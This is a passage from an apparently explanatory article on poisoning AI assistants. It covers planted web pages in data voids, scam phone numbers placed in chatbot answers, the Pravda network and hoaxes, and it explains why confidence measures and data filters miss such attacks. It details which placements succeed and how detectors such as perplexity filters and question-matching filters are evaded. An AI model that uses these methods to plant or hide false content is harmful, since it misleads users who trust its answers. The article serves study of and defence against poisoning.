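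Eleven days into their first test, the researchers deleted the articles. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the protocol when the test ended four days later. This fits the indexing lag described earlier.

The researchers reported their findings to all ten companies. According to the paper, the companies behind Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider it in future product work, which does not commit them to a particular fix.

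### One false page for each of 56 data voids

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested data voids, which are topics with little or no web coverage. They invented 56 claims about such topics, including a reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red, and published one web page for each. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which gave 504 answers.

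The false page influenced or appeared among the sources of 31% of the answers. Success depended heavily on where the page was:

| Site that held the page | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

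The bottom row is consistent with the other trial, where the self-hosted blog also failed. The wiki with the Veldane manual is closer to the top row, because search engines already index it and revisit it. Someone who edits an existing page therefore doesn't have to get a new one indexed, which is probably the step where every page in the bottom row failed.

Of the 149 answers that cited a false page or used its content, 109 (73%) gave no sign of doubt. The other 40 included a warning, for example that the claim was unverified. About 22% of all 504 answers therefore passed on false content without a warning.

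The tone of the question affected the warnings more than the use of the false page. The page turned up in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When it did turn up, 18 of 44 answers to sceptical questions included a warning (41%), compared with 8 of 50 answers to neutral ones (16%). A farmer who simply asks when to replace the seal is asking a neutral question, so a warning is less likely.

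Results also varied a lot between claims. All nine answers about the supposed political meaning of green jackets at a summit in New Delhi cited the false page on the subject, while other pages on equally established sites were hardly cited. Claims attached to a recent event did best, and those raised through questions that presupposed a conspiracy did worst. Guerra and colleagues hypothesize that such questions make the assistants more cautious.

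The 31% applies to subjects chosen because almost nothing else existed about them, and to users who already knew which term to ask about. For a well-covered subject, the rough 5% for the debate about programmers is a better guide, although it comes from one topic and different assistants. The 31% also comes from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

### Scams and paid influence

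In September 2026, Israeli experts described a campaign called Dark Sourcery, in which scammers got forged support details into assistants' answers. The forgeries in ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers included telephone numbers, email addresses and links, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* ("Israeli experts", 2026). Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the answers sent customers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one posing as Lufthansa's. According to the headline, the technology companies denied liability.

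Like the pump's seal life, a telephone number is a single short value, and the reader can't tell by looking at it whether it is right. Even a question about a well-known subject like Lufthansa can fall into a data void. If an airline publishes no telephone number for changing a certain kind of booking, the only pages that offer one may belong to scammers.

In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* reported a warning from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, that fake shopping sites were appearing in ChatGPT's answers as well as on the open web.

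These cases show that false pages reach ordinary users outside experiments, but not how often, because a collection of bad answers leaves out everyone who asked the same question and got the right number.

The moderators' reports that prompted Zhang and colleagues' supplement simulation are weaker evidence about how assistants behave. They show that somebody thought planting recommendations was worth trying, but not that any live assistant repeated one.

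Governments have paid for this kind of publishing too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that was presented as an American think tank's but was funded by Israel. It published more than half a million words in nine days, including about a hundred "reports", 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. An advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. Reporters traced the money and found that the site's apparent purpose was to make chatbots argue for Israel. Their reporting is good evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots, but it doesn't establish that any chatbot's answers changed.

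The article also warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, where its source is lost. This can happen, but the experiments described earlier suggest that this one site would have little effect. Half a million words is roughly 700,000 tokens, or about 0.00004% of a 2-trillion-token collection. That is roughly a thirtieth of the lowest share at which researchers have measured a planted preference, and much of that preference disappeared in post-training. Retrieval is the more immediate concern, because one of those reports could be the best match for a narrow question that nobody else has written about.

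### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Because few people read them, some researchers suspected that the sites were meant for AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known evidence for this in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Several linked to the network's articles.

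Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers attributed these references to gaps in reliable coverage and found little evidence that flooding the web with disinformation had manipulated the models.

Much of the difference between 33% and 5% could come from the questions. NewsGuard started with claims it knew the network had spread, and asked about each with an innocent question, a leading question, and the kind of question someone trying to produce propaganda would ask. This is a reasonable stress test, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary person asking about the war in Ukraine will get the network's version. People have often quoted the 33% as if it did.

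The live trial by Guerra and colleagues supports the data-void explanation insofar as it shows that flooding is unnecessary, since one page was enough when nothing competed with it. It doesn't rule out grooming, because a network that publishes on every minor story will also fill many voids, intentionally or not. A large volume of articles could therefore matter even if no model trains on them.

If the network's articles have changed the models through training, developers have to clean their training data. If the assistants are finding the articles through search, a reliable page on the same narrow claim could displace those articles fairly soon. The links in the chatbots' answers suggest that those answers drew on search, although training may also have influenced them.

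### Hoaxes and invented diseases

In June 2026, members of a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI systems spread a hoax that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after biting Donald Trump, who then died of it too. They posted fake tributes and forged screenshots, and commented as though the deaths were real, according to the Russian report *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026). A similar story later appeared on a site made to look like a local newspaper, which gave search systems a second apparent source.

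AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that when people asked whether the president was dead, DuckDuckGo's AI summary answered without hedging that "Donald Trump died, June 7, 2026, from rabies". Brave's AI search repeated the part about Vance. The posts gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, and Antipov reported the false answers on 27 June, so the answers took at most about three weeks to appear.

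The president of the United States is not a data void, because news about him is abundant. But no newspaper had a reason to report that Trump had not died of rabies, so almost all the text matching the story's wording came from the people who invented it. A system that also checked recent news about Trump would have found plenty of evidence that he was alive.

DuckDuckGo acknowledged the problem and said that it had corrected the answer. Brave replied that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth and that users should check the sources. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company took no action against the community because it considered the posts obvious satire. The satire may be obvious to people who read the posts on Reddit, but it is no longer visible once an assistant has reduced it to one plain sentence.

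In an earlier hoax, meant as a test, the researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and posted two fake papers about it on an academic networking site. The papers included thanks to Starfleet Academy, and one contained a statement that the entire paper was made up. Within weeks, by mid-April 2024, several assistants were treating the disease as real, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Microsoft's Copilot called it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity said it affected one person in 90,000.

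Smithsonian Magazine reports that some scientists also took the fake papers as real and cited them, evidently without reading them. NDTV identifies one such citation in the medical journal *Cureus*. A citation like this gives the false claim a second source that looks more respectable than the first and contains none of the jokes. NDTV also reports that the chatbots began to change their answers after Thunström publicised the experiment. By then, articles about the hoax had started to fill the gap in information on the topic.

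AI assistants can respond differently to the same parody. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented "Kyloren syndrome" from a parody paper as a medical fact. The Decoder, a technology news site, asked two other assistants the same question. ChatGPT's search noted that the paper was satirical, and Perplexity didn't cite it, though its answer digressed into the psychology of the *Star Wars* character Kylo Ren. A single query to each assistant is weak evidence of which is more reliable in general.

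### Telling retrieval from a changed model

In most of these cases the model almost certainly hadn't changed, though people often say a model has been poisoned when an assistant repeats a false page. Doubao repeated the invented details of the imaging technique within an hour of their publication, and no developer trains and releases a model that quickly. DuckDuckGo corrected its answer about Trump without waiting for a new model.

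Retrieval, as well as training, can explain why an assistant repeats a false page without linking to it or after the page has been deleted. In the trial by Guerra and colleagues, Gemini used content from a false page five times without citing it, and the pages were only weeks old, so it probably retrieved them. Doubao kept citing deleted articles from a stored copy.

A better test asks the same question with search on and with search off. The tester should use the same model version and start a new conversation each time, with memory of earlier chats disabled. A developer interface is more reliable than a consumer app because the tester can leave out the search tool. The tester should also repeat each question many times, since answers vary. If the falsehood appears only with search on, it came from retrieval.

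If it also appears with search off, the model may have learned it, but it may also be guessing or going along with a false premise in the question. The tester therefore needs an older version of the model, whose training data ended before the false page went up, and a control claim of the same kind that nobody ever published. Writing *F* for the share of answers that give the false claim with search off, the effect of training is roughly:

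(*F* new model − *F* old model) for the planted claim − (*F* new model − *F* old model) for the control claim

The subtraction removes any general change in how readily the newer model makes things up. For the Veldane, the control could be a wrong seal life for a similar pump, using a figure that never appeared online. Suppose the older model gives the planted 4,000 hours in 5% of its answers and the newer model does so in 30%. Over the same period, the control figure rises from 5% to 10%. The estimated effect of training is then 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points. The result for a single claim could still be due to chance, so a convincing test would use dozens of claims.

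Neither live-web trial included this comparison, because both studied only assistants that search. The comparison would be especially useful for the Pravda network, whose articles have been online long enough that newer models may have trained on them.

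## Why confidence does not reveal a poisoned answer

When live assistants repeated false claims from a web page, they usually gave no sign of doubt. A model's confidence depends on how consistently its training text and the passages it retrieves support an answer, and poisoning changes that text. Confidence can fall when true and false statements conflict, or when none of the retrieved passages answers the question. But if someone puts a false figure in the only manual for an obscure pump, no other text contradicts it, so the model's confidence may not fall.

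### Why training copies the frequencies in the text

Suppose the training text states the Veldane's seal life 15 times, 12 times as 4,000 hours and three times as 400. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to 4,000, and 1 − *q* the probability that it gives to 400. Training minimises the loss, which is the average of −ln of the probability given to each actual figure:

loss = −(12/15) ln *q* − (3/15) ln(1 − *q*)

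The slope of this curve is −0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 0.8. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.93 at *q* = 0.99. Near-certainty is expensive because each of the three true statements then adds a lot to the loss. The best probability for the false figure is therefore its share of the statements:

| False statements | True statements | Probability of the false figure | Entropy |
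|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 12 | 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 12 | 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.01 bits |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and one bit when two answers have half each.

The last row shows a well-known fact, and 12 false statements have almost no effect on it. The middle row shows a data void where somebody changed the only manual and other sites copied it, so the idealised model is completely certain of a false number.

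An attack like this can even lower the model's uncertainty. If no page gave the seal life before the attack, the model's answers would be guesses. Spread evenly over 20 plausible figures, those guesses would have an entropy of 4.3 bits, and 12 identical false statements would reduce it to zero.

If three true statements remain, adding false ones raises entropy at first. Entropy peaks at one bit with three false statements, then falls to 0.72 bits with 12 and 0.08 bits with 297. It is therefore the strongest warning when the attack is only half successful.

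*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration as a by-product of the same training. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a group of questions, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering the probability it gives those answers would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that correction if it is easy to learn.

The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such correction is left to make. The claim that ordinary training gets a model to that point is partly a conjecture, but their experiments support it. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models that had only been pretrained were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

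This argument works because most training text about the test questions is true, so a model that learns to match the text also learns to match the facts. When the text is false, the same training makes the model confident in the falsehood.

### Where real models depart from counting

A real model may learn neither figure for seal life from so few statements. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked an Olmo model at several stages of training and found that the chance of correct recall rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. By that rule, going from 12 statements to 120 helps about as much as going from 120 to 1,200. If the model has learned neither figure, its uncertainty should stay high, which would be a useful warning.

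Once a model has learned two versions of a fact, its probabilities seem to roughly match how often each version appeared in its training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports on four models with about 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on conflicting facts. On average, each model gave the two versions almost equal probabilities, between 34% and 43% each. Facts with only one version got 60–66%, well below the 100% of the idealised case, because some probability always went to other words.

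When the training text contains conflicting versions of a fact, a model often switches between them as the question is reworded. One of the four models tested gave both versions for 48% of the conflicting facts, and the other three did so for more than 65%. An auditor could therefore find contested facts by rewording questions, but this would not expose a false claim if the training text contains only the false version.

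The content of the errors matters too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Whether the models preferred the correct solutions depended on how the errors were structured, so they were not only counting how often each solution appeared. This is probably because correct solutions follow shared rules, so learning one helps with the others. No rule makes the Veldane's seal last 400 hours, so learning other facts probably doesn't help a model answer correctly about the pump.

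According to the same paper, if half of the statements are correct and the other half are errors of *N* different kinds, the correct answer gets a probability of 50% and each error only 50%/*N*. Honest mistakes about a seal's life would probably vary in this way, with one owner writing 40 hours and another 450. But an attacker repeats a single figure, so all the false statements support the same answer.

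Post-training can make the model look more certain than its training text justifies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration of pretrained models, as did having a model reason step by step before answering. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which instruction tuning worsened calibration, including OpenAI's own report on GPT-4. In one narrow test, the tuning pushed probabilities towards the extremes.

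Developers often lower a setting called temperature to make answers less random, which can have a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results, so an 80% chance of giving the false figure becomes 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the likelier figure, so users never see the true one.

### Challenging a model about a planted fact

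A farmer who doubts the answer might ask the assistant whether it is sure. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well planted facts withstand such questioning. They used 24 false facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained Meta model, on the mixture.

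The model usually kept to the planted facts when challenged. When the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, it gave the planted answers only slightly less often. It also kept most of them through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Measurements of the model's internal activations also mostly classified the planted statements as true.

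Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

Facts that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A seal life of 4,000 hours contradicts nothing that basic, so it is probably more stable. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference.

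In these experiments, the researchers had far more control over training than anyone gets by editing a web page. They chose the entire final training mixture and devoted half of it, about 20 million tokens, to one subject. Models usually learned the planted facts only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. This training came after post-training, so no later stage could weaken the planted facts. The results therefore show how a model treats a false fact once it has learned it thoroughly, but not how often an edited page could cause a model to learn one that well.

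Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the false facts in the model's instructions instead of its training data, which is closer to what happens in retrieval. The model still used these facts in its answers, but abandoned them much more often when challenged, because it could fall back on what it had learned in training. A model asked about the Veldane would have little or no knowledge from training to fall back on.

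### Low uncertainty after reading a false passage

In retrieval, the model reads the false text just before it answers. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested how this affects a model's uncertainty. They took 3,000 questions from two public datasets and had a language model rewrite the supporting passages to be plausible but false. Three models with 7 billion to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the true passage and 15 times with the false one.

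The researchers focused on questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own (more than 60% of its answers were right) but mostly got wrong after reading the false passage (less than 40% were right). A useful measure of uncertainty should rise on these questions, because the passage contradicts what the model had learned. But uncertainty stayed low in all three models, and its distribution narrowed. The effect was largest in Google's Gemma3-12B and modest in Fanar1-9b, an Arabic-centred model.

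True passages also lowered uncertainty when they helped a model correct a wrong answer. A drop in uncertainty after retrieval therefore shows that the passage influenced the model, but not whether the passage was true.

The measure itself needs some caution. Before a model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, each token has a raw score *a*. The researchers took the *K* highest scores and calculated:

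uncertainty = *K* ÷ the sum of (*a* + 1) over those *K* tokens

Higher scores mean lower uncertainty. Adding the same amount to every score would lower the measured uncertainty without changing the model's probabilities, so the measure depends on more than them. The main results average the uncertainty of only the most certain tokens in each answer, which may not include the false name or number. The researchers had compared several measures and found this one the most informative, so others may show a weaker effect.

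The researchers also told the models to answer only from the supplied sources, and to say they didn't know if the sources were insufficient, so part of the result may come from the models following these instructions. But the researchers adapted the instructions from Microsoft's documentation for building such systems, so some real assistants probably have similar ones.

In another test on one of the question sets, uncertainty stayed relatively stable in gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable parameters. The paper suggests that this model is better calibrated when passages are misleading. But if uncertainty barely changes when answers go from right to wrong, it doesn't warn users about the wrong ones.

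### More assertive wording

Users normally see only an assistant's wording. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, examined this wording using 100 questions about common misconceptions, answered by GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Without any passages to read, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. The main analysis covers only the questions answered correctly, which the models then answered again with three passages to read.

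Yigit-Sert read each response and scored its wording as 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral or 2 for assertive. The last two columns below compare the average score of the wrong answers with that of the wrong answers given after three clean passages:

| False passages among the three | Known answers lost, GPT-4o | Known answers lost, Llama | Rise in assertiveness, GPT-4o | Rise in assertiveness, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
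| None | 37.8% | 41.7% | Baseline | Baseline |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% | 1.61 | 1.59 |

A rise of 1.6 on a scale that ends at 2 means that the wrong answers after clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged. With three false passages, the average was at least 1.6, so most wrong answers were assertive. For example, a model that had correctly said the human brain has 86 billion neurons changed its answer to 97 billion, in an equally plain sentence.

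This result is harder to interpret because the models also lost about 40% of the answers they had known when given clean passages selected by an automatic search. Responses that didn't state the correct fact counted as wrong, so some of the hedged errors may have been remarks that the passages didn't contain the answer. If so, part of the rise in confidence comes from comparing those remarks with definite false answers, rather than from models wording the same kind of error more strongly.

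The sample is also small, with 28 scores for the known answers GPT-4o lost with clean passages and 42 for those it lost with false ones. One person assigned all the scores, and the paper reports a significance test for accuracy but not for assertiveness. The models may have copied the confident, encyclopedic style of the false passages, and both models date from 2024. The study is reasonable evidence that wording can become more assertive as answers become less accurate, but 1.6 is not a reliable estimate of how much this happens in current assistants.

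### Why asking again does not help

Agreement between repeated answers is a good way to catch a model that is making something up. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness.
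2. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "400 hours" and "it lasts 400 hours" count as one meaning.
3. The entropy formula is applied to the groups: semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(group) × log *P*(group).

Suppose a model knows nothing about the Veldane and its ten answers are 300, 400, 500, 600 and 1,000 hours, each given twice. Taking each group's share of the answers as its probability gives a semantic entropy of 2.3 bits, which correctly indicates that the model is guessing. After a successful attack, all ten answers are 4,000 hours, so they form one group and the entropy is zero.

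Semantic entropy works well for the errors it was designed to catch. Researchers commonly score an error detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated on exact wordings.

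The method used by Farquhar and colleagues detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them. The researchers explicitly exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data was wrong. They also tested the models without any retrieved passages, so their scores are not direct evidence about poisoned retrieval.

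Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly detectors do on consistent errors. They compared a model's usual answer with 15 random ones and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of detection scores over four models and two question sets:

| Detection method | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
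|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy's ability to detect these errors falls to about chance or below. This is partly by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which every answer agreed, while correct answers sometimes vary and so can look more suspicious. Token probabilities also did much worse, which is more informative because agreement doesn't determine them so directly.

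Random sampling at a low temperature can hide a minority answer as well. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which raises the probability of the false figure, 4,000 hours, from 80% to 94%. The chance that all 15 random answers give that figure is then 0.94¹⁵, or about 40%, even though a fifth of the statements in the training text are true. At a temperature of 1, it would be about 3.5%. A low temperature is therefore a poor choice for exposing a conflict.

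Larger models don't solve this problem. In models from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer with size, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, repeating a question therefore reveals a smaller share of their errors. The researchers studied ordinary errors, whose causes they didn't establish, rather than poisoned answers, but both look the same in an agreement test.

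Another model may not share the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap would probably be higher for errors caused by poisoned text, because different developers can collect the same false page and different assistants can retrieve it.

### When confidence does fall

If the retrieved passages don't answer the question at all, a model often becomes less certain. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave models passages that either contained the answer or were irrelevant. They chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question, to make the test harder. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

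| Passages supplied | Questions refused | Refused among those it could answer without passages | Correct answers or proper refusals | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 42.7% | 0.245 |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
| One with the answer, nine irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 86.3% | 0.079 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. For an answer given with 90% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

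When the models were given ten irrelevant passages, their confidence became more spread out and they refused to answer much more often. These changes were far from a perfect warning, since accuracy also fell and the models were still overconfident overall, but they show that irrelevant text doesn't always make a model sound confident.

One passage with the answer, among nine irrelevant ones, was enough to reverse this. Refusals disappeared, and confidence became high and concentrated. The passage was true, so the higher confidence was justified. But a poisoned manual also answers the question directly, and the model has no independent way to check it. It would probably have the same effect, though the experiment didn't test false passages.

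Contradictory passages are a harder case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked models to give a percentage for their confidence along with each answer. In ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, the four models they tested, all with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, were badly calibrated. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

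calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that always claimed 90% confidence and was right half the time would score 0.4. Averaged over four question sets, the models scored between 0.41 and 0.58.

The researchers then gave two of the models a true passage, either alone or with two others. When the other two contradicted it, the models still committed to one answer, with about the same average confidence as when they saw the true passage alone. Their calibration became much worse. When the other two passages were merely unhelpful, average confidence rose.

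That rise seems to conflict with the result for ten irrelevant passages, but the results probably differ mainly because of whether anything the model read appeared to answer the question. *NOVA* always kept a passage with the true answer, while Zhou, Huang and colleagues removed every such passage. *NOVA* also measured the confidence percentage the model stated, whereas they measured agreement and refusals. A stated percentage may miss a conflict that shows up when the model answers several times.

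These results suggest that the difference between forums and wikis affects confidence too. If the model reads both figures in a forum thread, its repeated answers might disagree, even if each one sounds certain. After a wiki edit, its answers can disagree only if the model has learned the true figure or found it on another page.

Conformal prediction, a more formal way of handling uncertainty, has the same weakness. It gives a list of possible answers instead of one, and a long list signals uncertainty. A developer first uses questions with known answers to set a threshold, so that the list will contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test eight retrieval methods on multiple-choice questions.

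Retrieval that improved accuracy usually also shortened the lists, but this pattern did not hold when the retrieved text was noisy. Retrieving more passages and showing the model cues of confidence could also increase confident errors.

Suppose the threshold admits any answer with a probability of at least 15%, and the edited manual leads the model to assign a probability of 95% to 4,000 hours and 3% to 400 hours. The list then contains only 4,000 hours. The 90% guarantee is an average over questions like those used to set the threshold, so any particular list can still be wrong. If the pages behind those questions weren't poisoned, the guarantee may not hold for questions whose pages are.

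Refusing low-confidence answers is still worthwhile because it removes many ordinary mistakes, as Farquhar and colleagues found with semantic entropy. But it can miss poisoned answers. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's answers are poisoned, and that 95% of the poisoned answers and 80% of the others pass a confidence threshold. Of every 10,000 answers, 95 poisoned and 7,920 other answers remain, so the poisoned share rises from 1% to about 1.2%. The farmer's wrong answer is probably among those that passed.

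## Checking sources, models and answers for poisoning

A model's confidence gives little warning of poisoning, so an assessor has to examine test scores, source text, the passages a search returns, the answers or the model's internal activity. Researchers built most available checks to catch attacks that leave more traces than one changed number in a manual.

### Why benchmark scores miss a targeted attack

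Benchmark scores are usually the first evidence an assessor has, because developers publish them. Suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 test questions correctly, and a targeted attack makes five of those answers wrong. Accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, from 80% to 79.95%. But the score typically moves by √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 points, when testers draw different questions of the same kind. This sampling error is eight times the drop, and testers would need about 2.6 million questions to reduce it to half the drop.

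Giving the old and new versions of a model the same questions removes this error, but a new version also changes many answers for reasons unrelated to the attack. If 400 answers change, each equally likely to get better or worse, the number of correct answers typically moves by √400 = 20. That is four times the effect of poisoning five answers, and five is a generous assumption for a subject as obscure as the Veldane.

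*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a test of 1,025 false biomedical facts. The researchers knew exactly which facts were false because they planted them, editing 1.1% of a model's parameters directly without poisoning any training data. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks didn't suffer. Alber and colleagues' poisoned models likewise matched clean ones on standard medical tests.

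Testing the fact itself avoids this problem. On a test of 20 questions about the seal, a successful attack could lower the score from 20 to zero. But an assessor has to choose the fact in advance, so they should start by listing the facts for which a wrong answer would do the most harm.

### Screening source text

The next step is to find out which pages those facts come from. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the training collection Alber and colleagues used came from unmoderated web sources. If only a few pages state a fact, a person can read them all. On a wiki, the edit history also shows when 400 became 4,000 and which account changed it.

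Nobody can do this for millions of pages, so developers use software, which often tests fluency. Some attacks contain strings of odd characters, which a filter can remove by discarding text with high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a filter works on the promotional texts they had used against research agents. They compared 300 poisoned snippets from user-written pages with 300 genuine snippets of similar length.

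The table gives the average score of each group, and more fluent text scores lower. AUROC, the detection score described earlier for semantic entropy, is here the chance that a detector ranks a poisoned text as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Genuine text | Poisoned text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, measured with GPT-2 | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Average rank of each token among GPT-2's predictions | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
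| Binoculars, which compares two versions of GPT-2 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

No test exceeded an AUROC of 0.68, and even these scores depend on treating fluent text as suspicious. A language model had written the poison, which read more smoothly than people's own posts. An ordinary filter, which discards the least fluent text, would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.675 = 0.325. It would do worse than random guessing and mostly remove genuine posts.

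Discarding the most fluent texts instead wouldn't help much. Perplexity scores vary more among genuine texts (a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for poisoned ones), so the most fluent texts are mostly genuine. If both groups of scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 1% of genuine texts would catch only about 0.2% of poisoned ones. The pump edit would be even harder to find, because changing one number leaves the manual just as fluent.

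A language model could also judge each text. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add 7–11% to an agent's model calls if it covered only user-written pages, and 33–61% if it covered every page. They didn't test how well it would work.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with PoisonedRAG texts in *When Context Bites* and found that the results depended heavily on the model. Across three question sets, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.54 to 0.57 for the larger Qwen3-30B. A developer could train a dedicated classifier, but Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no labelled collection of poisoned and genuine posts to train it on.

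### Too many false alarms

Even a much better detector would have trouble with a full training collection. Suppose the collection has 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The detector has a recall of 90%, which means that it catches 90% of the poisoned documents, and it wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

- poisoned documents flagged: 250 × 0.90 = 225
- clean documents flagged: about 200,000,000 × 0.01 = 2,000,000

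Only about one flag in 8,900 is correct. At a minute each, checking all the flagged documents would take one person more than 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work.

The developer could instead delete everything the detector flags. This would remove 1% of the collection and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to produce a gibberish backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The detector could therefore protect a model even though it is nearly useless for identifying poisoned documents. However, an attacker who inserted 2,500 documents would still have 250 left. The false alarms might also fall mostly on unusual technical pages, in which case deleting them would create more data voids.

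Keeping the flagged documents with a warning label is a poor alternative. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying it was fabricated to give models a false belief. Training on the documents still changed what the model believed, and the notices weakened the planted beliefs only for the most implausible facts.

### Checking the passages that a search returns

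Checking retrieved text is easier because there are only a few passages per question. Some attacks are also easy to recognise at this stage. PoisonedRAG texts often begin by repeating the question, so *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards close matches. This filter alone reduced the attack's success from 67% to 4% on one question set.

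The filter stopped working when the researchers reworded the copied question. It then discarded only about one passage per hundred questions, and nearly all the poisoned passages still ranked among the 50 the search returned. It would also miss the pump edit, since the manual doesn't begin with the farmer's question.

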